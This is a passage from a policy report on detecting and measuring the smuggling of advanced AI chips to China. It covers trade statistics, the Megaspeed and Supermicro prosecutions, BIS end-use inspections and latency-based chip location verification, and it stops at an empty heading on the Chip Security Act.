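| Lawful re-export | Imports and exports both rise | Export permits and buyers' import papers |
| Timing | A rush before a deadline, then a fall; or goods that leave in one month and arrive in the next | Order and delivery dates |
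| Higher prices | Value rises faster than quantity | Models and quantities on the declarations |
| Different rules on origin | Each country names a different trading partner | Freight papers for the whole route |
| Diversion | May look like any of the above | Serial numbers and buyers' names at each border |

Malaysia is building many data centers, which could explain the growth in its computer imports from all countries. In 2025 it imported $18.3 billion in computers, up 78.8 percent, and $7.1 billion in computer parts, up 57.4 percent, according to World's Top Exports. But equipment bought by smugglers would also raise those totals.

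Part of the April 2025 peak may reflect buyers stocking up before they needed licenses under the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on May 15. The later fall in trade would fit that explanation, but it would equally fit a fall in smuggling, because Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 to ship US-origin AI chips out of the country.

Electronics also move in both directions between the two economies. KrASIA reported that Malaysia's exports to Taiwan rose 86 percent year over year in April 2026, partly because of strong electronics sales. Some Taiwanese components may go to Malaysian factories for processing and then return to Taiwan.

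Researchers can rule out some of these explanations if they have the names of the companies and owners involved, which monthly totals don't show. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research organization C4ADS, combined Southeast Asian trade data with corporate records and Chinese government records. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including transshipment through Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under US scrutiny.

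Malaysia's government is in an even better position because its customs agency holds the declarations for goods that enter and leave the country. In March 2025, its trade minister said US officials had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips that entered or passed through the country had been re-exported lawfully (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Congress can't compel Malaysia to share the results, but Commerce could ask for them.

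### The Senate inquiry into American chips in Russia

A Senate inquiry about Russia had already combined trade data with company records. In September 2023, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, then led by the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, began investigating how American chips kept reaching Russian weapons despite export controls. It asked AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments for records, including those of their exports from 2021 onward to Russia and 10 other places, among them Kazakhstan, Turkey, China and Hong Kong.

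The companies reported the number of chips rather than their value, so price changes couldn't distort the figures. Blumenthal (2024) published the totals for five countries in a letter to the commerce secretary. The last column here is calculated from those totals.

| Destination | Chips in 2021 | Chips in 2022 | Increase | Share of the combined increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 86,435,802 | 140,633,056 | 63% | 73.7% |
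| Turkey | 14,523,007 | 31,574,164 | 117% | 23.2% |
| Kazakhstan | 1,936 | 1,918,771 | 99,010% | 2.6% |
| Armenia | 13,259 | 372,414 | 2,709% | 0.5% |
| Georgia | 375 | 13,014 | 3,370% | Less than 0.1% |
| Total | 100,974,379 | 174,511,419 | 73% | 100% |

Kazakhstan had by far the largest percentage increase, but it accounted for less than 3 percent of the additional chips. Its increase is still better evidence of diversion than Finland's, because Kazakhstan had bought almost none of these companies' chips before the war. It's hard to think of an ordinary reason for it to need 1.9 million a year later. Finland was already a large customer, so extra sales there could have many causes.

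*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that exports to Kazakhstan in 2023 were still more than 550 times the 2021 level. It said the surges in some countries had "few ready explanations other than the war".

This test didn't work for China and Hong Kong, which other researchers had repeatedly named as Russia's largest continuing sources of semiconductors. The four companies' exports to both fell every year from 2021 to 2023, but lawful trade there was so large that diverted chips could go unnoticed even as the total declined.

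The staff's account of the company records was more useful for identifying particular buyers. In early 2024 BIS gave each company customs data and asked it to compare the data with its records of customers, distributors and distributors' customers. All four found buyers that posed a risk of diversion to Russia and took steps to end those sales. AMD then ran its own search with commercial risk software and found 11 more. The staff concluded that the companies could have done this earlier, because similar data had been available from a Ukrainian research institute and in commercial products.

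Matching didn't always identify the end user. When BIS asked Texas Instruments about an individual who had bought chips on its website and seemed to be involved in diversion, the company could provide only the standard online certification, in which the buyer had ticked a box denying any military use. The company hadn't asked who would receive the chips.

Investigators also traced chips recovered from Russian weapons. Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines weapons in Ukraine, sent manufacturers the markings on components and asked who had bought them. Texas Instruments received more than 100 trace requests starting in August 2022, but took little substantive action until the subcommittee scheduled a hearing with a witness from the group.

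Much of this method would suit AI chips. A committee could request chip counts by country, starting before the controls took effect, and ask BIS to match customs records with sales records from Nvidia and the server makers. The matching should be easier than it was for Russia because there would be fewer chips to trace. The four companies sent 174.5 million chips to just five countries in 2022, whereas $2.74 billion would buy about 91,000 AI chips at $30,000 each. AI servers also have serial numbers, while many of the chips in Russian weapons were cheap components.

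Other parts would be harder to copy. Nobody recovers AI chips from a battlefield, so tracing them would require another way to get serial numbers from inside China. Malaysia and Singapore are also more like Hong Kong than Kazakhstan, because they have large lawful markets for computers. Steady or falling trade there wouldn't be evidence that diversion had stopped.

The two problems may be connected. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. At least one said it got them from Malaysia. These were sales offers, though, and a reseller may advertise goods it doesn't have.

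### The H200's detour through the United States

U.S. records cover licensed H200s much better than chips shipped directly from Taiwan to elsewhere in Asia. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), President Trump said on December 8, 2025, that he would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. BIS's licensing rule, which requires a laboratory test before export, took effect on January 15, together with a presidential proclamation that imposes a 25 percent duty when the chips enter the United States.

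The body of the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't mention China. It exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups and several other domestic uses, which leaves re-exports as the main target. Importers that re-export goods can often get the duty refunded, which is called drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

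Wyden and Neal argue in their Senate Finance Committee letter that the arrangement appears to be an unconstitutional export tax. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, but the administration would probably answer that it charges the duty on imports. If a court struck down the duty, the chips would still have to pass through the United States for the testing BIS requires, which would create import and export records.

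The duty has its own tariff heading, 9903.79.01, which is far narrower than the ordinary product codes. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), it covers chips, and goods containing them, in either of two ranges:

- a total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
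- a total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The H200 falls in the first range and AMD's MI325X in the second. The H100 computes as fast as the H200, but its slower memory puts it outside both ranges. Importers must still report one of the ordinary codes, 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30, but the extra heading separates the H200 and MI325X from nearly everything else under those codes.

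A committee could therefore use the duty collected to estimate the value of chips imported for re-export. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion in Chinese sales for the October 2026 quarter consisted entirely of H200s, and it declared them at their sale price, it would have owed $600 million in duty. A much smaller amount would need explaining but wouldn't necessarily indicate wrongdoing, because Nvidia could have imported some of the chips in an earlier quarter or lawfully declared an import value below the price its Chinese customers paid.

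The duty isn't an exact measure of exports to China. Customs defines an exempt US data center as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity for AI, so importers may owe the duty on chips for smaller sites unless another exemption applies. Some duty-paid chips might also go to other countries.

The duty applies when goods are "entered for consumption", the formal step that releases them into the US market. An importer might therefore avoid it by keeping chips in a foreign trade zone, where companies can store goods without formally importing them, and re-exporting them from there. The H200 licenses may forbid this, so a committee should check their terms.

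The export filing is the most useful new record because exporters have to enter the license number for licensed goods. BIS could match each filing to a license and determine how many of the approved chips left the country, when they left, and who was to receive them.

Public trade statistics will be harder to interpret because US and Chinese figures won't match, even if every shipment is lawful. The United States should record the licensed H200s as re-exports to China, but China should record them as imports from Taiwan, where they were made.

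## Criminal cases and the Megaspeed investigation

Trade statistics can't show who arranged a shipment or whether they knew it was illegal. Criminal investigators can often find out, because they can seize equipment, read suspects' messages and bargain with participants who plead guilty. Their cases are the strongest public evidence that people have smuggled restricted chips to China. But the cases cover only schemes that investigators discovered, and no trial has yet tested the allegations in the largest one.

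That case concerns servers made by Supermicro. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the center of several congressional inquiries. Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appeared to be the first time US law enforcement had officially linked the company to alleged chip smuggling.

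### What Megaspeed bought

In their November 11 letter, Warren and Coons cited the New York Times in writing that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced AI chips since June 2024. That figure is close to the $4.6 billion in imports that C4ADS traced to a company already under US scrutiny, which may be Megaspeed. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $4.8 billion would buy 160,000 chips, or fewer if the amount includes other server parts.

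A figure of $13 billion has also circulated, much higher than the senators' $4.8 billion. Both could be right if the higher one includes, for example, purchases by related companies, complete servers, or orders that suppliers never delivered. Without a breakdown, $4.8 billion is the safer figure to use, because the senators at least specified the buyer, the product and the starting date.

Neither amount measures diversion, because Megaspeed rents out computing power and could have installed every chip in Southeast Asian data centers. The legality of the purchases also depends on who controlled the company, because BIS's headquarters requirement covers Chinese companies' sites abroad. Warren and Coons asked the administration to preserve its assessments of the risk of letting Megaspeed or its former parent, 7Road Holdings, acquire chips. A committee would need delivery records and records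 of who owned Megaspeed on the date of each purchase.

### How the investigation unfolded

The Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce published a joint timeline on November 17. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) adds an earlier request that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described to lawmakers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives dates from the December indictment.

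| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Department of Justice |
| Late 2024 | US authorities seek records related to Megaspeed | Teter, in EconoTimes |
| Late February 2025 | Supermicro puts a compliance hold on Megaspeed | Indictment, in Inquisitr |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Department of Justice |
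| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Department of Justice |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in the criminal investigation | Department of Justice |
| October 2025 | Teter directs Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed | Teter, in a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary |

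Nvidia says it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed, as Gioino reports, and that may well be true. The late 2024 request is still important because a seller has good reason to look into a customer when investigators ask for records of its sales to that customer. A committee could ask Nvidia for its monthly delivery figures for Megaspeed and see how many chips it supplied after each request.

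Congress first demanded that records be preserved about 17 months after the inspection. The demands followed press reports that US officials suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, and that she'd had a personal relationship with Jensen Huang, who isn't related to her.

The members also wanted to know why Commerce had given up the lead. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Nvidia's intervention had stopped the department's inquiry. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), unnamed officials told the Times that Teter contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Kessler, the head of BIS, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department at its request. Commerce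 says it acted "strictly by the book". In their joint statement, the two departments said the transfer followed the June inspection and didn't mention Teter.

Teter confirmed part of this account. He told House investigators that he had raised Megaspeed with Kessler, who directed him to the enforcement officials. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said those officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. If so, he may have learned little from them. The messages that senators have asked Commerce to preserve could help show whether his contact affected the officials' work.

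### When did Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed?

Nvidia and the joint statement both date the block to June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered one in October. Nvidia may have stopped its own sales in June and widened the block in October, perhaps to include Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which it also blocked. Or one of the dates may be wrong.

The four-month difference could involve a lot of chips. For example, if Megaspeed spent its $4.8 billion evenly over the 16 months from June 2024 to October 2025 and paid $30,000 per chip, the last four months would account for $1.2 billion, or about 40,000 chips. Nvidia's delivery records should show whether it supplied any chips to Megaspeed during that period.

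Those records would have to include sales through server makers. Teter said Nvidia had been blocking companies associated with Alice Huang's network since November, but that it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. A server maker that doesn't know could continue to supply these companies.

### What Nvidia's checks found

Little is public about the results of Nvidia's own checks on Megaspeed. The House committee's summary of Teter's interview refers to up to 50 Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200, and its main AI chips are too powerful for the case-by-case review that BIS applies to the H200. Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to confirm the location of that many chips as a sign of smuggling.

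Whether he was right depends on how many chips Nvidia tried to find. If it looked for 50,000 and couldn't locate 50, a clerical error or a late delivery could be the reason. If it looked for a random sample of 500, those 50 would be 10 percent of the sample, which would suggest that about 16,000 of 160,000 chips were unaccounted for. A committee should ask how many chips Nvidia checked and how it chose them.

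Huang's answers about why Nvidia blocked Megaspeed changed within days. On December 1 he told House investigators that he didn't recall or know why, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). But a December 3 Fortune headline reported him saying that Megaspeed wouldn't open some boxes. If that was the reason, Nvidia's staff should have a record of which boxes and what was supposed to be inside.

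### The Shanghai data center

*Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in late November 2026, Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. If the report is correct, chips well above the licensing limits reached China.

Megaspeed did not necessarily send the servers. Alice Huang led the company only until 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), and a data center connected to her could have bought its equipment from another supplier. Serial numbers would be the best way to check, because Nvidia or the server maker could look up each machine's first buyer and delivery date, and investigators could trace the resales from there. Investigators would also need to know how many servers there were, because a small buyer could get a few on the resale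 market, but thousands would probably require an organized supplier.

### The denials and Huang's change of position

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. It says that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry, Inquisitr reports.

In his prepared statement for the December 1 interview, Jensen Huang wrote that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. He also wrote that the company hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that Megaspeed hadn't diverted any "to the best of my knowledge". Prosecutors haven't accused Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme. Two days before announcing the December indictment, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

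Huang's denials are mostly about what he and Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed smuggled chips. To judge the denials, a committee would need to know what Nvidia's employees had seen and whom they told.

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He didn't repeat this under oath, but the two parties describe his new position differently. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". According to the Republican majority's summary, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and didn't deny them, but wouldn't say whether he stood by his earlier statement.

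The committees published the transcript on December 4, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) places the exchange on pages 14 to 16. The same guide refers to testimony that Huang routinely deletes his messages, so some of the communications that senators want preserved may exist only in other people's files.

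Huang also told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion was difficult for Nvidia to control because it probably involved the company's "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reports. This is plausible because many companies can handle a server after Nvidia sells the chips. His concession matters politically because Nvidia's chief executive no longer disputes that there is a problem, but it adds little evidence, since he was referring to reports that others had already published.

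### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager there; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The servers were assembled in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

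Prosecutors allege that the men sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which repackaged some of them and sent them to China. Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) reports that the defendants also allegedly fabricated documents and staged non-working replicas of servers that had already left in order to pass audits. An auditor who only counted machines might not have noticed the substitution.

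Some news reports gave the size of the scheme as $2.5 billion. *Three men charged with illegally smuggling advanced AI chips into China*, a more detailed account, gives that as the value of the servers sold to the Southeast Asian company and $510 million as the value of those sent on to China. The company may have kept the other servers, sold them elsewhere, or sent them to China without leaving evidence that prosecutors could use. The $510 million figure is therefore the better minimum estimate of what was sent to China. At $30,000 per chip, it would represent at most 17,000 chips, since the price of a server also covers its other parts.

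The December indictment added a fourth man, Chinese executive Shuwei Shao. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. Prosecutors say some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military. The Korea Times reports that they also say one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If prosecutors prove these allegations, the case will support the military argument for the controls much better than a shipment to an ordinary internet company would.

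According to prosecutors, Supermicro's controls worked at first. The company put Megaspeed on hold in February 2025, and Nvidia says it did the same four months later. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass the compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, the order would have covered more than 8,000 chips, though an order doesn't prove that any reached China.

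The customer list that the House Select Committee requested from Nvidia in April 2025 could easily have omitted that order, because the nominal buyer was in Japan. Blocking Megaspeed by name wouldn't have stopped the order either. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia says it blocked the company, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers.

Officials have given few details about how they discovered the scheme. Blanche said only that the Justice Department, Commerce and the FBI had been investigating for more than a year. However investigators found them, the text messages quoted in the indictment are important evidence because they bear on what the defendants knew. A shipping record could show that a server went to Japan, but not that Liaw knew who wanted it.

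Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export control laws. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives, and the Associated Press reported that Shao is believed to be in China. Supermicro said in March that it was cooperating with the government and that the defendants had acted against its policies.

### The Texas case and other prosecutions

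The Justice Department announced a smaller case in December 2025. Prosecutors in Texas said that a smuggling ring had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The ring allegedly used false shipping papers and replaced Nvidia's labels with labels from an invented brand. By then, a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports, and prosecutors had charged two other men.

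At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. The $160 million includes attempted exports, so fewer chips may have left the country. President Trump's decision that month to allow licensed H200 sales to China didn't make the ring's shipments legal.

| Case | Amount | What the amount counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas ring | At least $160 million | H100s and H200s that the ring exported or tried to export | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025; prosecutors charged two others |
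| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | Servers sold to a Southeast Asian company | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw is awaiting trial; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Supermicro | $510 million | The servers from that total that allegedly went to China | Same case |

In their November 17 statement, the two departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office. The departments valued the semiconductors at "billions of dollars" but didn't name the cases or say how much reached China. Prosecutors announced the charges against Shao three weeks later, so he may not be among the 17.

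The December indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang, but not Megaspeed. In their November statement, the two departments had treated the investigation of the company as ongoing.

### What a criminal case can prove

A guilty plea is stronger evidence than an indictment, which contains only what prosecutors allege, but what a plea shows depends on the charge. People can be guilty of conspiracy even if the goods never arrive, because the crime is mainly the agreement to break the law. Sun's plea is therefore evidence that a plot existed, but it doesn't by itself prove how many servers reached China. The Texas pleas cover smuggling and unlawful exports, so they are better evidence that goods moved.

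Any quantity of diverted servers that prosecutors prove is a minimum for the total, because evidence that other sellers obeyed the law can't reduce it. If prosecutors prove that $510 million worth of servers reached China, that will refute any claim that no significant diversion occurred.

Adding the $2.5 billion and the $4.8 billion could count the same chips twice, because the Supermicro servers that Shao allegedly ordered for Megaspeed may be part of that company's $4.8 billion in purchases. It would also treat all the equipment that two companies bought as smuggled, which prosecutors haven't alleged.

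### Why cases can't give a smuggling rate

The number of chips in criminal cases depends on how many people smuggle and how many of them investigators catch. Suppose investigators catch 10 percent of all smuggling in one year, uncovering schemes that involve 5,000 chips, and the next year they uncover schemes that involve 10,000. The table shows two possibilities for the second year.

| | First year | Second year, if they still catch 10% | Second year, if they catch 40% |
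|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in detected schemes | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All smuggled chips | 50,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Change in smuggling | | Doubled | Halved |

A member of Congress could cite these criminal cases as proof that smuggling is out of control, and Commerce could cite the same cases to show that enforcement is working. Neither could support the claim without knowing what share of smuggling is detected.

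Some evidence suggests that enforcement has become tougher. The Commerce and Justice departments said monetary penalties in export control cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. But that figure covers all kinds of goods, and a few large settlements could account for much of the increase. Fines also don't measure what share of smugglers investigators catch.

Court cases also lag behind the smuggling. The original Supermicro indictment covers conduct in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors filed charges in March 2026 and expanded them in December. A rise in charges during 2026 may therefore reflect smuggling from one or two years earlier. To study a change in the rules, a committee should group cases by shipment date.

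Investigators are also more likely to catch smugglers who operate in the United States, where agents can search offices, obtain bank records and make arrests. Both cases here involved people or companies in the country. A scheme run entirely from Asia with servers built in Taiwan would be harder to discover and prosecute, so the share of US-based schemes that investigators catch would not necessarily hold for schemes based elsewhere.

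One large case can also make up most of the total. If the $510 million and $160 million figures are both accurate, the Supermicro case accounts for 76 percent of the two combined. If that case had gone undetected, the recorded total would have been about a quarter as large, even though just as many chips would have reached China.

The combined $670 million in detected smuggling equals about 0.6 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter. This percentage is a poor measure of how much smuggling occurs because it leaves out every scheme that investigators missed and compares smuggling in 2024 and 2025 with a single quarter's sales in 2026.

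To estimate a rate, inspectors would need to try to find a randomly chosen sample of chips, including chips sold to buyers nobody suspects. They would also need to check that the machines are real, since a replica can pass a simple count.

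## Inspections and location reports: checking where chips are now

BIS already sends officials abroad to carry out end-use checks on exported goods, but they visit few sites and don't choose them at random. Congress is considering another method for AI chips, in which the chips would help show where they are.

### How an end-use check works

BIS conducts pre-license checks before goods ship to find out whether the proposed buyer is genuine. After goods ship, it conducts post-shipment verifications to find out whether they arrived and what the buyer is doing with them.

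According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS analysts search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. They notify export control officers, who visit the buyer. The analysts then recommend one of three ratings to a supervisor:

- favorable, if the buyer is following the license terms and the regulations
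- unfavorable, if the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong place
- unverified, if the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the buyer wouldn't cooperate

An unfavorable rating should lead to an investigation. BIS is also supposed to put buyers with unfavorable or unverified ratings on an internal watch list.

American officers need the buyer's consent to enter a foreign data center, and often the host government's as well. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along, which rules out surprise inspections. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the buyer onto its Unverified List. That makes exports to the company harder but doesn't ban them. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. The policy gives companies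 a reason to press their government for access, but BIS can list a company without finding out where the goods are.

An officer also has to make sure that the machines are the ones on the shipping papers. Counting them isn't enough, because the Supermicro case allegedly involved replicas. Labels can also be misleading. Smuggling defendants allegedly used hair dryers to remove and attach them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. A better check would be to switch on the servers and compare the serial numbers stored in the chips with the seller's records.

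### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. The total covers all kinds of goods, and the report gives no separate figure for AI chips.

Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks, or roughly 1,620. Only 11 of these officers were posted abroad as of 2025, according to a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives. They averaged almost 150 checks each, or about three a week, and one officer often covers several countries. According to the same bill, the officers made more than 1,400 checks in fiscal 2024, so the number grew by at most 16 percent in a year.

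Other staff made the remaining checks. In a study of firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that employees of the International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, carried out some checks without guidance. BIS therefore couldn't be confident that these employees were qualified and impartial. Impartiality is a concern because their agency also promotes American exports.

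In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification. That is about 0.01 percent, which the inspector general described as "less than 1 percent". Most of the exports were probably ordinary goods that didn't need inspection, so the rate for sensitive goods should be higher. But the 1.8 million includes only exports from the United States, so it leaves out servers shipped from Taiwan.

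Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks, and the auditors found 99 of those checks still open. Officers hadn't carried out 23 of them. For most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit but the analyst had yet to rate the result and send it to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year.

Because of the delays, BIS hadn't put the Chinese parties in 13 cases with unsatisfactory results on its watch list, so they could have escaped extra scrutiny when they next tried to buy American goods. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit, and have since followed up on the 13 cases and accepted the auditors' recommendations. A committee that wants to know how many checks BIS made should ask for the date of each visit, because a list of selected checks may include some that nobody carried out.

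The enforcement summary in BIS's annual report doesn't give the number of unfavorable results. The yearly licensing report to Congress must include results, but only for checks on listed buyers in countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department does publish a rate for its separate program for defense goods. Less than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The State Department also chooses its cases by risk, so this rate doesn't mean that close to a third of American defense exports are diverted.

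More funding for BIS hasn't necessarily meant more inspections of AI chips. GAO found that the agency's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, while funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But BIS used the largest recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and for a new office that works on the security of American communications technology. In the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the agency asked for $239 million for defense-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, partly to expand enforcement abroad. BIS also reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026 but doesn't give a number.

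### What a random sample could show

Inspectors can learn a lot about a large stock of chips by checking a small random sample. If a share *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need to check 299 chips if 1 percent are missing, or 59 if 5 percent are missing.

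| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance that 50 checks would find one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% |
| 5% | 59 | 92% |
| 10% | 29 | 99% |

The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Finding all 299 chips would make it unlikely that 1 percent or more of the stock is missing, but it wouldn't prove that none are. In a stock of 160,000, almost 1,600 chips, or about 200 eight-chip servers, could still be missing.

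The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately. Smugglers usually take whole servers, so an inspector who finds one server and counts eight chips has made only one independent check. Checking 38 randomly chosen servers would cover 304 chips, but if 1 percent of the servers were missing, inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering it.

Replicas also make the task harder. If smugglers have replaced half of the missing chips with fakes that fool the inspector, detecting that 1 percent of the chips are missing takes 598 checks.

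BIS doesn't inspect a random sample of chips. That would require a complete list of chips and their supposed locations, which the agency lacks for chips sold without a license. Nvidia and the server makers could supply much of that list.

BIS picks targets that already look suspicious. This is a sensible way to catch violators with 11 officers, but it probably makes the share of unfavorable results higher than it would be among all buyers. Refusals and advance notice lower that share, because the worst offenders may keep inspectors out or have time to prepare. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so BIS's results can't be converted into a smuggling rate.

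Even a thorough inspection shows only which chips were there that day. The buyer could ship its servers to China the next morning, or could have borrowed machines from another site for the inspection. Inspectors might catch borrowed machines by visiting several sites at once, or by recording serial numbers and checking whether any appear at two sites. Some buyers disappear before they can be inspected. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that buy chips and then vanish, while smugglers relabel the chips and ship them to China.

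### How a chip could report its location

Location reports could cover the time between visits. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning as one option, but satellite signals are weak inside a data center and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* therefore recommends measuring how quickly a chip responds to a message. GeoComply sells location services and has an interest in the outcome, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also found this approach the most promising.

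A test would work as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The landmark's operator calculates the greatest distance the signal could have traveled in that time.

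Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is different each time.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so a round trip of 20 milliseconds means the chip is at most 2,000 kilometers from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delays. Smugglers can make a chip seem farther away by adding to the delay, but they can't make it seem closer than it is, because signals can't travel faster than physics allows. A cautious regulator would also allow for radio links, which carry signals about 50 percent faster than fiber and would raise the limit to 3,000 kilometers.

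A useful test needs a landmark near the chip's declared location. With a landmark in Singapore, a 20-millisecond reply wouldn't rule out China, because the southern tip of Hainan island is slightly less than 2,000 kilometers away. A reply within 5 milliseconds would rule it out, since the chip could be no more than 500 kilometers away by fiber or 750 by radio. A data center with a good connection in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, should reply that quickly. Replies to several landmarks could narrow the location further.

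The method depends on keeping the secret key inside the chip. If someone copied the key, a computer in Singapore could respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shanghai.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because the chip may have moved or the network may be congested. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, broken, in storage, or in a data center whose owner has disconnected it from the internet for security. Commerce would need to follow up on these cases, perhaps with an inspection.

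A fast reply doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent a server in Johor over the internet, and every chip in it would pass the test. A Chinese company could also own the data center. BIS's headquarters requirement treats such a site much like one in China, but a distance measurement doesn't show who owns it. Commerce would still need ownership records and the cloud company's customer contracts.

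Location reports could also help buyers who follow the rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that owners could use them as evidence that they haven't diverted their chips, which could make compliance less of a burden.

### The Chip Security Act

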